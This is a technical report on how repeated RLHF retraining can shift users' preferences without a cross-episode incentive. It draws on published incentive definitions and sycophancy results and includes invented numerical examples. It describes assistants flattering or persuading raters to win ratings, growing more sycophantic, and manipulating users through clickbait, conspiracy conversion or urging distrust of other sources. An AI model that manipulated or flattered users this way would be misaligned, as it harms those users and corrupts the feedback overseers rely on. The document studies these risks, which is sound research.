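# How RLHF Can Shift Users Over Repeated Retraining Without Any Incentive to Do So

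## How feedback training is divided into episodes and repeated in rounds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model using people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it for qualities such as tact or helpfulness, which are hard to write down as a rule but fairly easy to recognise when comparing two answers. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Among these stages, RLHF mostly handles style and subtle preference. Those are matters of taste, so the result depends on whose taste the developer samples and when.

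### From a comparison to an update

The developer starts with a model that already follows instructions, usually because it has learned to imitate answers that people wrote, and keeps a frozen copy, called the reference model, for later use. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, which set the pattern for much later work. The researchers sampled between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked hired labellers to rank them. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

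A second network, the reward model, then learns to turn a prompt and a response into a single score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual statistical assumption, which is that the probability of a person preferring response $y_A$ to response $y_B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

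Here $x$ is the prompt and $r$ is the score. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a response that leads by one point has a probability of about 73%. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The score does not depend on who judged, so where labellers disagree, the reward model learns some compromise between them.

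In the last step the language model (the "policy", in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning) writes responses to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

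where $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term is a penalty. It grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, and $\tau$ sets its weight. Developers include it because the reward model is only an approximation, and a policy that drifts far enough will find responses that score well without being any good.

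The optimiser takes $\rho$ and $r$ as given. The policy enters the formula only through its responses and the penalty on them, so no term accounts for how a different policy might change the prompts people send later or how they judge the answers.

### Ratings from the users themselves

Ouyang and colleagues employed about 40 contractors, but other people had written most of the prompts. A developer can instead use ratings that users leave while talking to the assistant. A user who presses thumbs-up judges one response without comparing it to another, so the comparison formula does not apply directly.

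In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a response would receive a heart reaction, and used the predicted probability as a reward alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used simulated users and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which needs only individual examples labelled good or bad, not pairs. In each iteration, they collected conversations with the latest model, labelled them thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained a new model on the labelled conversations.

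The change of algorithm matters less here than the change of judge. A contractor works from written guidelines and rates answers to other people's questions. A user rates the answer she has just received, and she is also the person on whom that answer has whatever effect it has. With contractors, an assistant's influence on its users can enter later training mainly through the prompts they send. With thumbs-up data it can enter through the verdicts too. (Contractors are not sealed off, of course. They read model output all day and may well use an assistant at home.)

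### Where credit stops

A reward arrives after the choices that led to it, so training needs some rule for which choices to strengthen or weaken. This is credit assignment. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to Marvin Minsky, who in 1961 asked how to spread the credit for a success over the many decisions behind it. The standard quantity for the purpose is the return, the sum of rewards from the present step $t$ to the end of the episode $T$:

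$$Z_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} R_k$$

$R_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. An episode is the unit over which training sums and credits reward. The sum stops at $T$, so a reward that arrives after $T$ adds nothing to the return of an action taken before $T$.

For InstructGPT, each episode was a single response. The model answered a prompt, the reward model scored the answer, and the episode ended. Researchers call this set-up a bandit, after the slot machine, where each pull is independent of the last. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that the reward comes only with the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word), while the optimisation runs token by token, so the opening words of an answer still share the credit for the whole answer's score.

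Episodes can be longer. Some conversations in the experiments of Williams and colleagues run for two turns, and in one setting a simulated user asks for advice, acts on it, and then rates what the assistant says next. A reply there can earn reward by changing what the user does, if the rating falls within the same conversation. The heart classifier, by contrast, reads up to ten turns of history, but its label applies only to the latest reply. Influence on a user can therefore earn reward within an episode, and how far back that reward reaches depends on where the developer drew the episode's boundary. This report is about influence that outlasts the episode.

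Even when a developer treats each conversation as a separate episode, training can reward the model for effects beyond it. *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes the unit that a developer would naturally call an episode, such as one interaction with a chatbot, from the unit over which training actually puts pressure on the model. The two can differ, for instance when a developer trains many models side by side and keeps those that do best at the end. The choice of signal can also extend what is rewarded beyond the conversation. Han and colleagues mention a user's return the next day as one possible signal, which would do this by design. They chose hearts, partly because hearts were associated with retention. A heart rate ten percentage points higher on a user's first day accompanied 8% higher odds that the user was still active in days 8 to 14. This is a milder case, because the reward itself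 depends only on the heart, although the developer picked the heart with later behaviour in mind. Suppose for now that neither problem arises and that each conversation earns credit only from its own ratings.

### Retraining rounds

Developers usually repeat feedback training more than once. They first train the reward model on an early policy's responses. As the policy improves, its responses score higher than most of those the reward model was trained on, and according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), scores in that higher range become unreliable. Developers then collect judgements on the new policy's responses, refit the reward model and update the policy again. A retraining round is one cycle of deploying the model, collecting judgements and training on them.

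*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls the procedure "iterated online RLHF". Its researchers deployed several snapshots of the model at once because RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied and they wanted diverse data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that developers typically repeated the process weekly, with crowdworkers talking to each new model. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes learning during a deployment from learning between deployments, and adds that the two can overlap.

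*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a periodic training scheme as a baseline. The researchers gather 400 batches of choices, train a model, gather 400 more batches with the new model, and then train again from the original starting weights on all 800. Because each run restarts from those weights, an intermediate model affects the next one only through the feedback collected with it. Old feedback stays in the pool, so half of the data in the second run is new, but only a tenth is new by the tenth run. A change in how people judge would therefore show up more slowly under this scheme than if the developer trained on recent feedback alone.

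The timeline below follows one user through two rounds, with the episode set at one conversation. The user and the dates are invented.

| Time | What happens | Where the reward goes |
|---|---|---|
| March, version 1 in use | A user asks whether her business plan is sound. The assistant agrees with her, and she presses thumbs-up. | To the assistant's replies in that conversation |
| Late March | She comes to expect agreement. | Nowhere: this event has no rating |
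| 1 April, retraining | The developer trains version 2 on the March ratings. | To each March conversation, according to its own ratings |
| April, version 2 in use | She asks about a second plan. The assistant agrees, and she presses thumbs-up. In early March she would have preferred criticism. | To the replies in the April conversation |
| 1 May, retraining | The developer trains version 3 on the March and April ratings. | To each conversation, according to its own ratings; the March conversation gets no share of the April thumbs-up |

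Training changes the model's weights rather than storing individual replies, so a high rating on one agreeable answer makes agreeable answers a little more likely in similar conversations, with the same user and with everyone else.

### Why the next round's feedback may differ

The feedback distribution consists of who gives feedback, which prompts they give it on, and how they judge the responses. Any of these can change between March and April.

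*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that a learning system causes in its own input data. The paper describes two forms of it in systems that recommend news and other content. In covariate shift, the mix of users changes. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material attracts people with extreme views and drives moderates away, even if nobody changes their mind. In concept shift, the same person comes to respond differently, as when exposure to a false story makes it seem more accurate later.

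Average approval can rise because some users leave or because users change, and the two are hard to distinguish in the data. Suppose that half of an assistant's users like agreement and give an agreeable answer a thumbs-up 80% of the time, while the other half are sceptics who do so 40% of the time. The average is 60%. If two in three sceptics stop using the assistant, the users who like agreement make up three quarters of those who remain, and the average rises to 70%. If instead every sceptic stays but starts giving a thumbs-up 60% of the time, the average also rises to 70%. A reward model trained only on prompts, responses and ratings will learn the same thing in both cases. The developer would have to follow individual accounts over time to tell them apart.

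Even that would not catch everything, because the people who rate messages are not the same group as the people who use the assistant. Han and colleagues found that roughly 0.1% of messages received a heart reaction, and that these reactions clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what they call AI bonding. The mix of raters could change a good deal with little change in the mix of users.

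People may also ask for different things when the model changes. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that the prompts customers sent to the older GPT-3 were generally not phrased as instructions, whereas the prompts used to train InstructGPT came largely from customers using early versions of it. Customers may have adapted their prompts to the model, or the two models may have attracted different customers. Either way, the prompts a developer collects depend on which model people were using.

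### Two claims that sound alike

In the business plan example, training in March rewards the assistant for agreeing with the user, and in April she expects agreement. Assuming that credit stays within the conversation, training did not reward the assistant for changing her. The March reply would have received the same thumbs-up even if she had forgotten the conversation by that evening.

Training can shift users even if it does not reward shifting them. Whether a shift is rewarded depends on which quantities enter the update, and leaving it out of the update does not guarantee that people will stay the same once the model is in use. Similarly, a baker who sweetens his bread because sweet bread sells today may lead the town to prefer sweeter bread, even though he has no stake in what it will like in ten years. Krueger and colleagues note in a footnote that removing the incentive for a behaviour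 does not prohibit the behaviour, "which may still occur incidentally". They add that one would not want to prevent every change of preference, since some changes come from good arguments or evidence.

The example assumes that people come to expect agreement from an assistant that agrees with them. Whether assistants have this effect, and how strong it is compared with everything else that shapes a person's tastes, are empirical questions. But if they do, some of the ratings that shape version 3 come from people whom version 1 helped to change, and training may keep strengthening the behaviour that changed them, even though it never rewarded the behaviour for changing them.

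## What separates an incentive to shift users from the effect of shifting them

An assistant that changes its users by accident has an incentive to do so under one published definition of "incentive" but not under another. The business plan example is a case where the two definitions conflict.

### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive being present, being revealed to a learner, and being pursued by it. An incentive for a behaviour is present to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could score better by driving away users who are hard to predict,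 so an incentive to do that is present. The incentive is hidden if the learning algorithm gets no information about how its choices affect the mix of users. Even when the incentive is revealed, the recommender may fail to pursue it, because it is too hard to learn which recommendations drive people away or because making better predictions would raise its score more.

The same terms apply to an assistant. If users who expect agreement are easier to please, there is an incentive to make them expect it, because the assistant would get more approval over a year. Limiting credit to the current conversation hides this incentive but doesn't remove it. Krueger and colleagues warn that developers who don't know what is hiding an incentive may reveal it by making a harmless-looking change to the algorithm. In their experiments, adding an outer loop that selected among learners had this effect.

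In their footnote about behaviour that occurs "incidentally", Krueger and colleagues also distinguish between having no incentive to change people's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive is often better, since an assistant with an incentive to preserve preferences might hold back a good argument.

These definitions are difficult to apply to RLHF because they attach an incentive to a behaviour without specifying why the behaviour is rewarded. Suppose agreeing earns more approval today and also makes users easier to please next month. A learner with no access to next month's ratings will still learn to agree, and an observer who sees only the behaviour could wrongly conclude that the learner is pursuing the later gain. Krueger and colleagues avoid this problem in their simplest tests by making the action that improves future data reduce immediate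 reward, so a learner that reliably takes it must be responding to what comes later. An observer can't draw the same inference from an agreeable reply that increases approval both now and later.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person as having a cognitive state $\theta_t$ at each step $t$, which includes whatever affects her evaluation of the system, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state. The model also includes an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which does nothing at every step.

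Definition 5 gives the name "natural reward evolution" to the distribution of sequences $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$ that results from inaction over $H$ steps. By Definition 6, a policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution. By Definition 7, an objective leads to "incentives for reward influence" if this is true of every policy that is optimal for the objective:

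$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every optimal policy } \pi^*$$

The word "every" matters because there is no incentive if two replies earn the same reward and one of them leaves the user as she would have been anyway.

Definition 7 does not require the change in the person to raise the reward. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an objective that rewards a system only for acting randomly, so the optimal policy is as random as possible. If random actions happen to change people in that environment, this counts as an incentive to influence them under the definition, even though the changes add nothing to the reward. The researchers accept this consequence. They argue that earlier work assumed accidental effects are less harmful than the results of a direct incentive, and they doubt that assumption. They cite the simulated recommender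 in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), where users became more interested in whatever they saw, and preferences drifted somewhat even under random recommendations.

Carroll and colleagues apply the same reasoning to systems that look only one step ahead, with clickbait as their example. But when $H=1$, the sequence in Definition 5 contains only $\theta_0$, the person's starting state, which no action can change. Read literally, the definition therefore implies that a one-step system never influences anyone. Their conclusion about clickbait makes sense if $H$ is instead how far ahead the system plans while the interaction itself continues, an alternative reading that the paper gives in an appendix. This reading is also the natural one for an assistant that developers train on single conversations and then deploy for months.

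The choice of baseline is harder to settle. For clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. For an assistant, inaction might mean silence, last year's model, or a world without assistants. If the baseline is silence, an assistant that answers factual questions correctly influences nearly everyone who asks, because it changes their beliefs, so influence in this sense is not evidence of harm. A developer could also reach different verdicts on the same model by changing the baseline.

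### Influence that leads to reward

A stricter definition comes from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and there are special nodes for the system's decision $D$ and its utility $U$. For training, $U$ is the reward. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$, such as a user's opinion, if for all optimal policies

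$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D\,]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is total utility, $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the system observes before it decides, and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken if the decision had been $d$. The left side is the expected utility when the user's opinion is what it would have been had the system chosen $d$, while everything else follows from the decision the system made. If swapping in that other opinion does not change utility, there is no control incentive. The formula does not specify which $d$ to use. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version, which requires only that the two sides differ for some alternative decision in some situation that can occur.

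Because the condition is "not equal" rather than "less than", a system that would lose reward if its users changed also has a control incentive over them, in this case an incentive to preserve their preferences. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes the question as whether optimal policies would benefit, or suffer, from gaining control over the variable. Krueger and colleagues often prefer that a system have no incentive either to change users' preferences or to preserve them.

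The definition also considers only changes the system could bring about. Carey and colleagues added this restriction because, under an older notion, a chess program always had an incentive for its opponent to resign at once, even if it had no way to cause this. Farquhar and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues both paraphrase the control incentive as what a system could achieve if it could set $X$ independently. A reader could easily take that to mean setting $X$ to any value, which would bring back the chess problem.

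Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram "admits" a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. This means that with such a path, some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive, but without one, none would. They also address side effects, where all optimal policies may affect $X$ in the same way but there is no control incentive on $X$ because it leads to no utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention by the agent's reasons for choosing its policy and requires the same kind of path, so a change that leads to no utility is not intended either.

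### One assistant, two verdicts

An example with invented numbers shows the disagreement. In March, the assistant earns a reward of 0.8 for agreeing with a user's business plan and 0.6 for criticising it. Agreeing also makes her expect agreement in April. The assistant will agree with her in April too, which earns 0.9 if she expects it and 0.8 if she does not.

Suppose training credits the March reply only with the March rating. Agreeing is optimal and gives a reward of 0.8. The reward would still be 0.8 if the assistant agreed but her expectations turned out as though it had criticised, so there is no control incentive on her expectations. Suppose instead that training credits the March reply with both ratings. Agreeing then gives a total of 1.7, but the total would be only 1.6 if her expectations turned out as though the assistant had criticised, so there is a control incentive. Definition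 7 does not distinguish between the two schemes, because in each the only optimal policy is to agree, and agreeing leaves her different from how she would have been without the assistant.

A developer who applies the path criterion has to decide which diagram to draw. A diagram of the whole year would contain a path from the March reply through the user's expectations to the April rating, even if training never used that path. Farquhar and colleagues argue that the developer should inspect the diagram for which training makes the system optimal. If training assigns credit only within a conversation, that diagram covers only the conversation.

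A training signal that rewards the March reply for raising April's reward is a cross-episode incentive. User shift is the change in the users themselves, whether or not training rewarded it. Either can occur without the other:

| Case | Assistant example | Incentive under Definition 7? | Control incentive on the later user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive and effect | Training credits each reply with a month of later ratings. The assistant learns to make users distrust other sources, and they rate it higher afterwards. | Yes | Yes |
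| Incentive without effect | Training uses the same credit, but stops before the assistant has found any reply that changes users. | Yes | Yes |
| Effect without incentive | Credit ends with the conversation. Agreeing earns more approval today, and users come to expect it. | Yes | No |
| Neither | Credit ends with the conversation. Users ask for unit conversions and judge later answers as they would have anyway. | No | No |

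The second row is possible because both definitions concern optimal policies, and a trained model may be far from optimal. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is not pursued.

The definitions disagree only on the third row, which is the case that matters most for ordinary retraining. Definition 7 is the safer guide for judging what happens to people, because a user who has lost her taste for criticism is just as badly off whether or not the loss was rewarded. The path criterion is better for explaining why training produced the behaviour, and so for predicting what would happen if a developer changed how far credit assignment extends. It cannot rank incentives by strength, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, and it depends on a correct causal diagram.

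Farquhar and colleagues say that removing a control incentive is enough only when the state in question is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people already meet influences from many directions. But stability could fail, they note, if the content a user finds most interesting, given her current views, also radicalises her. A system that rewards interest would then reliably radicalise her without gaining anything from it. They call this an incentivised side effect. Agreement that pleases a user now but makes her less open to criticism would be another example.

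### Persuasion before the rating and after it

Influencing the rater can still earn reward within an episode, even when the episode is a single reply. The rater reads the reply before she judges it, so the reply can change her, and that change can affect her rating, before the episode ends.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on when the user judges the system. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and would give −100 to a system that showed him one, but a single exposure turns him into a believer who would give the same action +100. A system with a one-step horizon learns to leave him alone if it is scored by Bob as he was before the exposure, but its best single step is to convert him if it is scored by Bob as he is afterwards. They consider standard RLHF close to the second case, because people compare answers after reading them. Without special measures, they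 write, training may lead a model to win over annotators by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

One-episode reward encourages influence over the person who is about to rate, but not over whoever rates in later episodes, even if that is the same person. Suppose an assistant's praise puts a user in a good mood, she presses thumbs-up, and a month later she has come to want praise from every assistant. Training rewarded the good mood because the thumbs-up depended on it, but not the lasting taste for praise, which came too late to affect that rating. A single reply can produce both a rewarded change and an unrewarded one, and the first may well cause the second.

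When raters are hired, the people who rate a model's responses can be different from the people whose habits those responses change. A contractor may rate a response higher today because it sounds confident, and over months the same tone may change the habits of customers who never rate anything.

### The fixed-user comparison

An experimenter can look for a cross-episode incentive by repeating the training with simulated users who are reset before each conversation to their state before the first round. The assistant can still earn reward by persuading a user within a conversation, before she gives her rating. If the assistant learns to agree just as strongly in this second run, it could learn to do so without users changing between conversations.

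The published method closest to the fixed-user comparison is what Farquhar and colleagues call a fixed-state intervention. They train a system on the reward it would have received if the user's preferences had not changed, so it gets no credit for changing them. Everitt and colleagues propose something similar for a recommender, scoring it on the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. Both methods hold the user fixed only for scoring while the real user keeps changing, whereas the fixed-user comparison keeps the actual user the same.

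A weaker result in the second run is harder to interpret, because training can respond to changed users without having been rewarded for changing them. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice-cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. Under the fixed-state intervention, the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short one. Similarly, if users have come to prefer agreement, the next round of training will strengthen it further. A run with fixed users will lack that extra strengthening even if no credit passed between episodes.

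A third run could help separate the two explanations. Its users would change on a preset schedule that the assistant's replies cannot affect. This closely resembles the "state baseline" that Farquhar and colleagues use in scoring, where preferences evolve by a fixed rule. If agreement grows as much with scheduled users as with responsive ones, the extra strengthening came from adapting to changed users.

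Equal results do not rule out a cross-episode incentive either. If the immediate reward alone is enough to make the assistant agree every time, such an incentive could go undetected in the original run because agreement cannot increase further. The experimenter should therefore compare how quickly and how strongly the behaviour develops, preferably in a setting where it does not reach its maximum. The comparison also does not show whether users shift at all. To find that out, the experimenter has to measure users in the original run against a baseline, which again raises the problem of choosing an inaction policy.

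Real people cannot be reset between conversations, so outside a simulation the fixed user has to be a model fitted to early ratings. Everitt and colleagues caution that this model must predict what the original user would have clicked, without including the effect of posts she had already read. They suggest training it on posts offered individually. This is difficult for assistants because many of the people who could give "early" ratings have been talking to chatbots for years.

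## How reward for one conversation can strengthen a behaviour that changes later users

If training never credits a behaviour for its effects on later conversations, it can strengthen that behaviour only because of the ratings it earns in the current one. But the behaviour may change how people judge responses, and the next round of training relies on those judgements.

### The term that the update leaves out

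Let $J(\pi, D)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under feedback distribution $D$. For simplicity, think of $D$ as a few numbers, such as the share of users who prefer agreement. The next distribution depends on the present one and on the model that people have been using:

$$D_{k+1} = F(D_k, \pi_k)$$

Imagine a developer who wants the highest total reward over two rounds and can adjust the weights $w$ of the first model. If we hold the second model, $\pi_2$, fixed, the derivative of the total is

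$$\frac{d}{dw}\Big[J(\pi_w, D_1) + J(\pi_2, D_2)\Big] = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J(\pi_w, D_1)}{\partial w}}_{\text{reward now}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial J(\pi_2, D_2)}{\partial D_2}\,\frac{\partial F(D_1, \pi_w)}{\partial w}}_{\text{reward later, through changed users}}$$

Per-episode training uses only the first term. It treats $D_1$ as fixed and makes the answers that score well under it more probable. The second term, the cross-episode incentive, is the product of the model's effect on its users, $\partial F/\partial w$, and the effect of changed users on later reward. Leaving this product out of the update does not remove the model's effect on its users.

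In the business plan example, the first term corresponds to the 0.2 that agreeing gains in March, and the second to the 0.1 that it adds to the April rating. The first term alone is enough to make the assistant agree.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, make the same split for prediction models that change their own data, such as a bank's model that judges default risk by how many credit lines a customer has open and so leads customers to open more. They divide the gradient of the loss into a part that treats the current data as fixed and a part that comes from the model's effect on the data. Repeated gradient descent, a common method, uses only the first part. It takes one step on the current model's data, deploys the result and collects new data. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), this method can still converge if the data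 respond weakly enough to the model.

The two parts of the gradient can have opposite signs, as a small example from Izzo and colleagues shows. The model is a single number $w$, its loss on a data point $z$ is $wz$, and deploying it moves the average of $z$ to $a_1 w + a_0$. With the data held fixed, the gradient is that average. The full gradient is $2a_1 w + a_0$, so the omitted part is $a_1 w$. If $a_1 = 1$, $a_0 = 0.4$ and $w = -0.3$, the fixed-data gradient is 0.1, so repeated gradient descent reduces $w$. The full gradient is −0.2, so $w$ should increase. Small steps of repeated gradient descent each lower the loss on the current data, but they carry $w$ down to −0.4, where the average loss is 0, compared with −0.04 at $w = -0.2$.

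In the business plan example, the omitted term would have added to the pressure to agree, but here it would have worked against the update. Cutting off credit at the end of the conversation therefore also removes any penalty for changing users in ways that lower approval later.

A developer would have to deliberately add back the term for how the data respond to the model. Izzo and colleagues estimate this response by comparing successive deployments, but their method needs at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters. Language models can have billions of parameters, and nobody will deploy one that many times, so ordinary RLHF is unlikely to include the term this way.

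### Immediate advantage

A behaviour's immediate advantage is how much more reward it earns than the alternatives within its own episode, under current feedback. For agreement with the business plan, this is the March gain of 0.2. Training in round $k$ tends to strengthen a behaviour if its advantage under $D_k$ is positive, regardless of $D_{k+1}$.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version of this condition for sycophancy, by which they mean agreement with a user's mistaken belief. They treat the learned reward $r$ as fixed and study the policy that exactly solves the usual objective of high reward minus a penalty for leaving the base model. This policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Here $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, the inverse of the penalty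 weight $\tau$. For any bounded measure $g$ of an answer, the average of $g$ changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

The covariance is positive when, among the answers the base model already gives to a prompt, those with more of $g$ tend to get more of the weight $e^{\beta r}$. Let $g$ be 1 for agreeing answers and 0 for correcting ones, and let $p$ be the share that agree. For small $\beta$ the change is then approximately

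$$\beta\, p(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{correct}}\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is a mean reward. The sign depends only on the gap between the two means. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero for a model that almost never agrees, so if a model reliably corrects a certain mistake, there is little agreement for training to amplify.

Under stronger optimisation, a behaviour can become more common even if its mean reward is lower. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 5, so agreeing answers average 0.5. If half of all answers initially agree, the exact formula gives agreeing answers a new share of 49% at $\beta = 0.1$ but 85% at $\beta = 1$, because at the higher value the exponential gives the few very high scores most of the weight. A developer who optimises hard therefore needs to check the highest-scoring agreeing answers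 as well as the typical ones.

The reward gap comes from the people who compared the answers. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability that they prefer the correction. If the raters' choices fit the reward model's formula, agreement gets the higher mean reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still get the lower mean reward. For example, this happens if nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, even though agreement wins 54% of all comparisons.

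Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreeing with the user above correcting them. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on those prompts as the number of samples grew, and less common on the others.

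So correction had the immediate advantage on most of these questions. But the questions have checkable answers, and agreement probably does better when a user asks about a business plan. The researchers also instructed a model to agree or to correct, and the gap may be different for answers a model gives without such instructions.

The theorem covers one round of training and doesn't include later users. But it holds for any bounded $g$, so $g$ could be the expected amount by which an answer changes the person who reads it. One round of training increases the average change per conversation if, among the answers the model already gives, those that change people more also get more weight. Raters need not approve of the change or even notice it, as long as it tends to accompany something they like.

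### How changed users affect the next round

When users shift, a behaviour's immediate advantage can grow, shrink or stay the same. If people who have received a lot of agreement come to prefer it, the next round of retraining strengthens agreement more than the last one did.

Suppose users like a confident tone, and after some months of it they stop checking sources. If they still rate the tone the same way, training keeps strengthening it at the same pace. This case may be the hardest to notice, because a developer who watches only the ratings sees no sign that the users have changed.

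Clickbait, for example, can shift a user in a way that lowers her later approval. Carroll and colleagues model a recommender whose user is either in a normal state or disillusioned. A normal user gives clickbait a higher reward than ordinary news, but clickbait disillusions her and makes her harder to please. With invented numbers, suppose a normal user gives clickbait 8 and news 5, while a disillusioned user gives clickbait 0 and news 1. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait first, then gets 1 for news from the disillusioned user. Its total is 9, and two items of news would have given it 10. A system that plans for both steps shows news first and clickbait second, for a total of 13, because there is no later step for the clickbait to affect. Carroll and colleagues report optimal policies with the same pattern, showing clickbait at horizon 1 and news at longer horizons,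 except on the last step of a fixed episode.

Influence can therefore be optimal at the shortest possible horizon. Clickbait would still have the higher one-step reward if the user forgot everything overnight, so the user's disillusionment is not what makes it optimal.

If a developer then retrains on ratings from disillusioned users, news scores higher and the next model shows less clickbait. But this correction comes a round late, and it may not restore the user's trust because it responds to the ratings. It also happens only if news outscores clickbait. If disillusionment only cut clickbait's lead from 3 points to 1, training would still strengthen clickbait, but more slowly. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) allows for a similar limit on traits such as sycophancy and warmth, which users may stop preferring in extreme form. Until that happens, the paper describes repeated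 preference training as a plausible way for a trait to keep growing.

Per-episode training does not strengthen behaviours that would bring reward only later. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point on the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. Even so, simple policy-gradient learners that received credit only for the present step almost never learned to cooperate. Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, has the same structure if each action gets the score that Bob would give it at the time, because converting him brings a benefit only from the third step.

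### Four rounds of agreement

This example and its numbers are invented. At first, half of an assistant's answers are agreeable ($p = 0.5$) and half are critical. Users prefer the agreeable answer with probability $q = 0.55$. An answer gets a reward of 1 if users prefer it and 0 if they do not, so the average reward is $q$ for agreeable answers and $1-q$ for critical ones. The immediate advantage of agreement is therefore $2q - 1$, or 0.1.

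In the exponential form that Shapira and colleagues use, such a gap adds $\beta(2q-1)$ to the log-odds of $p$. Here $\beta = 2$. After each round, $q$ moves 20% of the way towards $p$, on the assumption that people come to like what they get. The last column shows the same training with users whose $q$ stays at 0.55.

| Round | Share of agreeable answers $p$, users shift | Users' preference $q$ after the round | Share of agreeable answers $p$, fixed users |
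|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.599 | 0.560 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.654 | 0.579 | 0.646 |
| 4 | 0.722 | 0.607 | 0.690 |

The assistant learns to agree in both runs. Over four rounds, $p$ rises by 0.222 with shifting users and by 0.190 with fixed ones, so about six sevenths of the increase would have happened without user shift. User shift only speeds up the learning, and only in the later rounds. The runs look the same after two rounds, but in the fourth, training adds 0.31 to the log-odds with shifting users and 0.20 with fixed ones.

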